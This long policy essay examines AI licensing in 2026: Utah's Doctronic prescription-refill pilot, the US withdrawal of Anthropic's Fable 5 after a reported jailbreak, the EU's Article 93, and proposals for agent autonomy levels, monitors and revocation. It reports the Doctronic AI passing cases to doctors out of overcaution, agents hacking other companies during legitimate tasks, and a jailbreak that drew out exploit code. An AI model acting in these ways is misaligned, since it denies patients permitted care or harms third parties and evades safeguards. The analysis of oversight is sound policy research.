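The state published results in May. The percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* imply the following for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information; second sided with the AI | 4 |
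| Recommended renewal | Both doctors wanted more information | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The AI was right to do so | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The AI was too cautious | 9 |

The first doctors to review the AI's recommended renewals approved 91% of them, and second doctors raised the total to 97%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, called the review "very reasonable". But the second doctors saw only cases that the first had questioned, so their review could only raise the approval rate. If they had also checked the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. Some of these disagreements reflect ordinary differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with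 each other.

The state gave percentages without the number of cases, a practice that Bubbles' *If it looks like a press release* criticises. Without that number, readers can't judge how precise the percentages are. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals and both reviewers had questioned three of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a symptom, the reviewer might not know the patient had it. Similarly, the laboratory graders of IDx-DR could not find disease that the photographs did not show. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

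Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because it had often been too cautious. That would help patients, but phase one should then start again, because the earlier results would be from a different system. The state, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

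Utah had little direct evidence about renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main study compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's and doctors' treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81%, but the study did not test renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first.

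About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which doctors disagreed with its AI as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside security test had found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit to misuse the system deliberately. The state replied that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs. This reply is reasonable for honest patients but doesn't address people who set out to deceive the system. The checks on identity and existing prescriptions are more relevant to that risk, because they limit what someone could obtain by deceiving the system.

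### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. They had learned of the trial only after it began. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, made a similar point in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The reply is a good defence of phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals without independently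 validated evidence of safety. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Doctronic's broader defence is that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even by his figures, faster renewals would not address the causes of most of those deaths. The benefit could still be large, but the state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of one.

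### How Utah narrowed the trial

The AI office proposed several changes on 6 May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026):

- **Heart rhythm drugs:** remove flecainide and similar drugs from the list.
- **Blood thinners:** ask about bleeding before each renewal of three named drugs, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient reports any. Require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year.
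- **Steroids:** ban autonomous renewal of short courses, and require regular visits for long-term prednisone.
- **Chlorthalidone, a diuretic:** require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.
- **Health records:** encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline.
- **Liability:** delete a clause in Doctronic's terms stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

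These changes would restrict the AI most where a mistake could do the most harm and leave the rest of the trial running. The state's slides list one drug removed, clearer procedures for others, and changes to the rules on records and liability. Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs.

The office did not make health records compulsory. It argued that doing so would exclude many patients without a regular doctor, and that the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the new blood tests in the same memo. The office also noted that pharmacists already make emergency refills from dispensing records alone. But it conceded that recent medical information matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

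Removing the malpractice clause leaves open who pays for a mistake. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not decided whether a company like Doctronic is responsible as a doctor would be.

A new state law, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), also took effect on 6 May. It requires the AI office to audit companies regularly during their agreements, and allows two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a trial can run for three years. It also specifies that a company has no property right or licence to take part, which should make it harder to challenge a withdrawal. The law does not mention prescribing. The governor signed it on 18 March, according to the Better Utah Institute,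 a month before the board's letter.

### Licensing clinical AI like a doctor

A waiver is temporary, so Utah will need a permanent system if the trial succeeds. One option in the state's slides is a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor an AI much as hospitals supervise new doctors.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argued for licensing AI in this way in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. The FDA's device rules work best for a narrow tool from one manufacturer, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A general medical chatbot may combine one company's model with another's training and a third's add-ons. Under the proposal, as described by CHLPI, a developer would get a licence for its base model with a defined scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores, work under supervision and be retested regularly. According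 to Medical Dialogues, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk tasks, and the developer for lower-risk tasks that the AI performs on its own.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed scheme in April 2026, which Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI:

1. The AI must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams.
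2. It then treats a set number of patients in a particular clinic while human clinicians review the cases.
3. If it performs adequately, it gets a licence for defined tasks in that setting, renewable every one or two years.

A new federal office would issue the licences, which would bind the states. Utah's third phase would go further than Bergman's example of a first licence, which allows an AI to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

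Bergman's scheme is safer in one respect, because it licenses an AI for a particular setting instead of licensing the base model. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software whose good results for its vendor did not guarantee good performance elsewhere.

Some state legislators want a faster route. Bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states draw on the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. The template combines three classes of licence with four autonomy levels and guarantees a decision within 90 days of a complete application. But the governing board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do. That is a serious flaw in a graduated system, because a minority of the board could block a restriction even after evidence of harm.

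The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorises it by statute and the FDA approves, clears or authorises it. The bill does not require exams or a supervised period, so any such steps would have to come from the FDA or the states. Doctronic's system would not qualify unless the FDA authorised it, and a temporary waiver might not count as state authorisation by statute. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee.

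One objection to licensing AI the way doctors are licensed is that exams written for people may not predict a model's errors. An exam covers a small sample of medicine, but it works for people because those who do well on it usually have related skills that it does not test. A model may lack those skills. It could answer every written question about internal bleeding, because the questions supply the symptoms, and then fail to ask a real patient about them. It may also have seen similar questions in training.

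The exam is only the first test, and supervised practice should reveal mistakes that it misses. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI takes the same approach. Digital Health Insights reports that the paper's suggested "board exam" would also cover safety behaviour and communication.

This is convincing only if the supervised stage is long enough. A model's blind spot can affect patients in every clinic that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients, so the model needs a longer record than a doctor does before it works alone. Reviewers should also interview some of the patients, because the chatbot's notes will not show which questions it left out.

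## Government limits on frontier AI models in 2026

Utah's contract with Doctronic lists the drugs that one AI system may renew. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no such list of uses, so a government that wants to limit one has to decide what to limit. In June 2026 the United States forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then persuaded its rival OpenAI to release its newest models to only about 20 companies at first. In August the European Commission gained the power to have a model taken off the EU market. So far governments have used these powers to limit who can use a model and, less directly, what it will help with, but not how independently it may act.

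### The executive order and the Accord

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
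3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

The 30 days cover the period before release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the public must wait after that. It states that it creates no mandatory licence, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The threshold depends on capability, so a model that can carry out a long attack unaided would presumably score higher, but the order does not ask anyone to decide how much a model may do unsupervised.

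The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

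A second set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. Neither commitment makes a model's release depend on what an auditor finds.

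### A partial order that became a total one

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The company was already giving different users different levels of access before the government intervened.

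On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

The directive would have let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A partial withdrawal works only if the company can carry it out. Waymo could comply with California's freeway order without stopping its city service because it can program its cars to avoid freeways.

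### Conflicting accounts of the reason

Reuters reported that the letter warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Center for Data Innovation cites reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

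These accounts could all be partly true, since a jailbreak would matter more if foreign spies could use it and the company was slow to respond. But the public can't check the government's assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the general quality of the safeguards can't have been the government's reason.

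The jailbreak looks minor. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the withdrawal did not deprive attackers of anything the report had revealed.

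The order may still have guarded against a broader jailbreak, which could have given the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. On 12 June the government may not have known how far the technique extended. That uncertainty would justify a short suspension while experts checked.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work on security standards, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public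 the next day after a 19-day absence.

By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Nobody has said publicly which of these steps the government required. Lutnick's final letter refers only to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the settlement produced no published standard for imposing or lifting such an order.

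A 99% success rate is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use to catch successful attacks. A published standard would have to specify both how often a single attempt may succeed and how much a repeated attack may achieve.

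Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have proposed part of such a standard. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use those scores to match its response to the danger. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so the government would need to test the scores itself.

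### The cost of withdrawing a whole model

The June order took Fable 5 away from everyone who used it for writing, research or ordinary programming, to deal with one cybersecurity hazard. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, said that each day without the model disrupted its product and operations (Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*). The shutdown also prompted calls abroad for AI that does not depend on American companies (Hsiao, 2026, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*).

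A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send cybersecurity requests to an older model, as it now does with requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. This would have been the closest equivalent to taking Waymo off the freeways. One difficulty is that, by Anthropic's account, the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read code and fix any flaws, which programmers do routinely. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier stops 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

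The second difficulty is that a jailbreak defeats the mechanism that would have to enforce the limit, so a regulator that has just seen one classifier fail has some reason not to rely on another.

Even so, the narrower limit looks better after the first few days. If the classifier blocks a harmless request, the user still gets an answer from the older model. Anthropic could have set the classifier to block more than necessary until it had finished the repair, and the government ended up relying on a classifier anyway.

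Such a severe response could also discourage disclosure. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if those that are open about them face recalls.

Some models cannot be recalled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and the developer loses control, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

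### An untested legal power

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce often sends such letters about semiconductors bound for China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Kessler said that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

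It is unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which normally means revealing something like source code, but a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique known as distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release, even though an expert could, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

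Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

No court settled the question. Legion sued on 23 June to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic objected publicly but complied and negotiated. Neither side has described a route of appeal or a deadline for a decision. By contrast, California's written procedure entitles a robotaxi company to a prompt hearing even after an immediate restriction.

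Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits, proportionality and court review. Those conditions would have allowed a quick suspension in June but required the government to justify extending it.

### OpenAI's limited release

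Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the models to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release.

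Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default. The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later made the threat explicit, telling Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's path.

The request disrupted OpenAI's customers much less than the June order disrupted Anthropic's, because nobody yet depended on GPT-5.6. This is a good reason to impose limits before release where possible. But early limits rest on less evidence, and the government has not published what it learned during those 12 days.

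### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a written power where the United States improvised. The EU AI Act's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do any of the following:

- comply with its obligations under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
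- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can also demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission says it will start with technical discussions and use these powers if discussions are not enough. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model.

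This is close to the ladder of penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, and it gives the Commission milder options than withdrawal. Oddly, the article applies the condition about serious concern to measures that reduce a risk but does not repeat it for withdrawal, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the most extreme measure. The Commission must still find withdrawal "necessary and appropriate", and a company could argue that this requires at least as much evidence.

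Article 93 gives the Commission a broad power to require risk reduction. The Commission could probably use it to ask a developer to disable a feature that lets a model work for hours unattended, or to make the model ask for approval before certain actions. Either measure would limit the model's autonomy, but the article does not mention autonomy, and the Act does not set out levels of autonomy or the evidence needed to move between them.

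### Graduated access or graduated autonomy

On one reading, the United States already has a graduated licence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "de facto licensing", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June. OpenAI's models went first to the government, then to approved companies, and then to the public. Anthropic lost a permission and regained it in two stages. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

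The other reading is that these steps control access and leave autonomy alone. The details of the June releases support it.

| Measure | Who could use the model | What it would help with | How independently it could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No foreign nationals; in practice, nobody | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Return of Mythos 5 on 26 June | Approved organisations | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5 | No limit announced |
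| First release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June | About 20 approved companies | Some versions had relaxed safeguards | No limit announced; one mode used several agents |
| Return of Fable 5 on 1 July | The public | A new classifier blocked more requests | No limit announced |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the limited release included Sol, the most powerful version, with an "ultra" mode that divides work among several AI agents. A licence that graded autonomy would probably have withheld that mode until the company had evidence from supervised use. Instead, the first customers got the most autonomous mode along with the other features, and the government's approval concerned who those customers were.

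The order in which Anthropic's models returned also fits the second reading. Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government trusted its users. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a sound reason for this order. It argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, because otherwise attackers can do a lot of damage before anyone fixes the weaknesses.

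The June system was a graduated licence for access, with no published tests for moving up or down. Licensing access was reasonable given the hazard the government had in mind, a person using the model to attack someone. Making the model stop for its user's approval would not have helped, because a malicious user would approve each step.

Access limits do much less to prevent harm that a model's user never wanted. A careful company with government approval can give an agent a legitimate task, and the agent can still break into another firm's computers while doing it. CyberScoop links recent incidents of agents hacking other companies to a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let a federal agency order developers to install ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Throttling is at least a partial measure, but it slows an agent without adding supervision.

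## Whether autonomy levels can be licensed for general-purpose AI agents

The limits governments put on frontier models in 2026 controlled who could use them. A licence for autonomy would instead limit how much an agent built on such a model may do before a person steps in. Such a licence requires a scale of autonomy levels, a test to place an agent on that scale, and a way to keep the agent at its assigned level. Researchers have proposed versions of all three, but none of the proposals discussed here is law yet.

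### Five levels and a certificate

Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Full control of the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks in parallel | Can edit the plan or take over any task |
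| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Can approve or reject |
| L5 | Observer | The agent never asks | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

A developer can run the same model with the same tools at any of these levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the scale to 30 agents already in use. Chat assistants fell between L1 and L3, while browser agents, which operate websites for the user, reached L4 or L5. Users of five of the 30 agents could not easily intervene until the agent had finished. Autonomy also varied within single products, so a licence would have to cover a particular way of running an agent.

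An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government body, a non-profit or a private company could issue it. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Any change to the agent's specifications or environment, such as a new tool that can edit a database, could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply for renewal, with a faster review for minor changes.

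An autonomy case can support a safety case, for example by showing that the agent always consults someone before it acts. It does not show that the agent is safe, since even an L1 agent can give disastrous advice.

The proposed test is less convincing, because it measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, whereas the certificate is supposed to cap how much the agent does without asking. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and evaluators rate it L5 if it completes enough of them. If it fails, a standby user starts approving and rejecting actions, then offers advice, and so on until the agent passes. A careless agent that never consults anyone might need a lot of help to pass and so get a low rating, although nothing stops it from acting alone. A better test would include actions that need approval and a user who doesn't reply, to see whether the agent waits.

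*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a simpler measure, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of human interventions. This measure is easier to audit than a role. A law would also have to define which systems need a certificate, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers and leading companies still disagree about what an agent is.

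### Liability and registration

Autonomy levels can also be used to decide who pays for harm. The policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025) takes its model from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself. An earlier Act gives similar protection against civil claims. Insurers compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

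The brief proposes its own five levels for agents. Liability would fall mostly on users at the lower levels and shift toward developers at levels 4 and 5. (The summary starts this shift at level 3, while the main text leaves liability at that level with the user.) Courts might hold developers of level 5 agents liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This would give developers a reason to build in control points, such as a user's approval for each payment.

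Interface acknowledges that there was little evidence for the British scheme, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads under the Act. The Act requires a regulator to authorise a car before anyone uses it in self-driving mode, so British law shifts liability away from the user only after an approval that has no equivalent for agents. Users who were free of liability might deploy agents carelessly, so the brief would keep a duty on them to choose and oversee agents with care.

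Liability also depends on finding someone to sue. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records defined attributes and offers legal protections as an incentive to join. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract for resolving disputes. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also discusses registering frontier models and autonomous agents. A July 2026 commentary in Fortune describes a proposal in Delaware for a new legal form, the "artificial intelligence company", which would give injured people a defined entity to claim against.

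*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an existing registry, a blockchain system called ERC-8004 that gives each agent a portable identity, collects clients' feedback and records independent checks of the agent's work. But an owner can transfer the identity to someone else, so a client may learn little from a good record about who runs the agent now.

Registration would make a licence easier to enforce, but a registrar does not judge how much an agent should do alone. Werbach's bond comes closest to providing that judgement, because whoever guarantees the bond has a financial reason to assess how much autonomy the agent should have.

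### Authority that falls when evidence weakens

Several designs from 2026 adjust an agent's authority while it works. In Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), the user sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do and lists the changes to the agent that leave its permission valid. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink freely but can grow only when specified evidence supports it. If the agent changes in a way not on the list, for example by switching to another company's model, the permission ends.

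The ceiling matters because the agent's own session often produces the test results and success rates that would justify more authority. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can make its effects exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly predicts its effects. The proof does not show that real monitors meet those conditions.

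Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is genuine from whether it still applies. A safety test of a trading agent in calm markets is still genuine during a crash, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade alone. The authorization system would then require human approval or restrict the agent to simulated trades, even though the agent had not changed.

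*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes five autonomy levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, with automatic demotion when test results or live performance worsen. The paper also examines 45 real coding sessions by one developer and estimates that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Only 42% of the edited tasks that the agent had marked complete had such a check, compared with a proposed target of 95% for the second-highest level. The measure includes checks that the code failed, so the gap could be wider.

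The profiles drafted in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) come close to licences. Hsu is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. Each profile covers one deployed agent and states its autonomy tier, its field of work, its permitted and prohibited actions, the controls around it, and the changes that would void the profile. A bank can assert a profile from its own records, test the agent itself, or have an independent assessor test it.

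A simpler version is already in use in a laboratory. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices. At first, the agent writes each measurement step and the operator runs it. The operator can then let the agent run the steps itself, and can withdraw that permission at any time. If the agent detects a possible danger to the equipment, it stops and returns to the supervised mode. It once stopped because of a leakage current and resumed after the operator judged the leakage acceptable and granted autonomy again.

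| Design | What lowers the agent's authority | What its authors have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | A change that the user did not approve in advance | A mathematical proof |
| Shajari | Evidence that no longer applies | Scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, including cuts and recovery but not gradual widening |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Worse results in repeated tests or live use | The record-keeping, on real sessions, but not the demotion rule |
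| Hsu and colleagues | A change on the profile's list, or a breach of its limits | A draft specification |
| *HERA* | A safety concern, or the operator's decision | Real measurements in a laboratory |

The evidence is thus much better for lowering an agent's authority than for deciding when to raise it.

### What enforcement needs

A certificate cannot restrain an agent by itself. To enforce one, a regulator or operator needs:

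- an identity that links the agent to an accountable person or company and to its exact configuration
- credentials that allow only the stated actions and expire after a short time
- a log that the agent cannot alter
- a way to revoke permission before the next action takes effect.

Revocation is hard because approved actions can wait in a queue. In Shajari's example, a system approves a trading order under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. A checkpoint in front of the broker compares the two version numbers and rejects the order because they differ. Revocation can't stop an order the broker has already accepted, so the checkpoint has to be as close as possible to the irreversible step.

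Khan and Kumar K S found that 1.1% of the edits their agents requested never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would record changes that never happened. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the raw logs contained what looked like passwords or access keys. Their system removes such material before storage and links the entries cryptographically, which exposes later tampering.

Technical standards are advancing faster than legal ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate. It also cites Microsoft's identity system for agents and an NVIDIA platform, launched in September 2026, that can act from separate hardware to quarantine an agent. These systems can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for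 it.

In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify standards for authenticating agents to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. An article in AI Frontiers argues for a voluntary registry in which each party decides how much to check based on the transaction's risk. In banking, Hsu and colleagues note that guidance from the federal bank regulators in April 2026 left agentic AI outside their rules on model risk.

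### How much autonomy people grant

Levels L1 to L4 depend on a person paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

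Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

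Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on ordinary permission settings, also found that people approve too much. People who judged actions one at a time approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond what the task needed, while people who had written permission rules in advance approved 66.8%.

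A licence should adopt the rule that Hsu and colleagues propose for the middle of their five tiers, where a person must approve every material action. If the logs show that people approve actions reflexively, the agent counts as operating in the next tier up, whatever its settings require. Under this rule, much of Claude Code's manual approval would probably not have counted as human control.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better than asking them to approve each action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that users were reading the plans.

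Automatic demotion also needs a reliable fallback. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but manual approval was the weaker safeguard in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An agent that pays invoices

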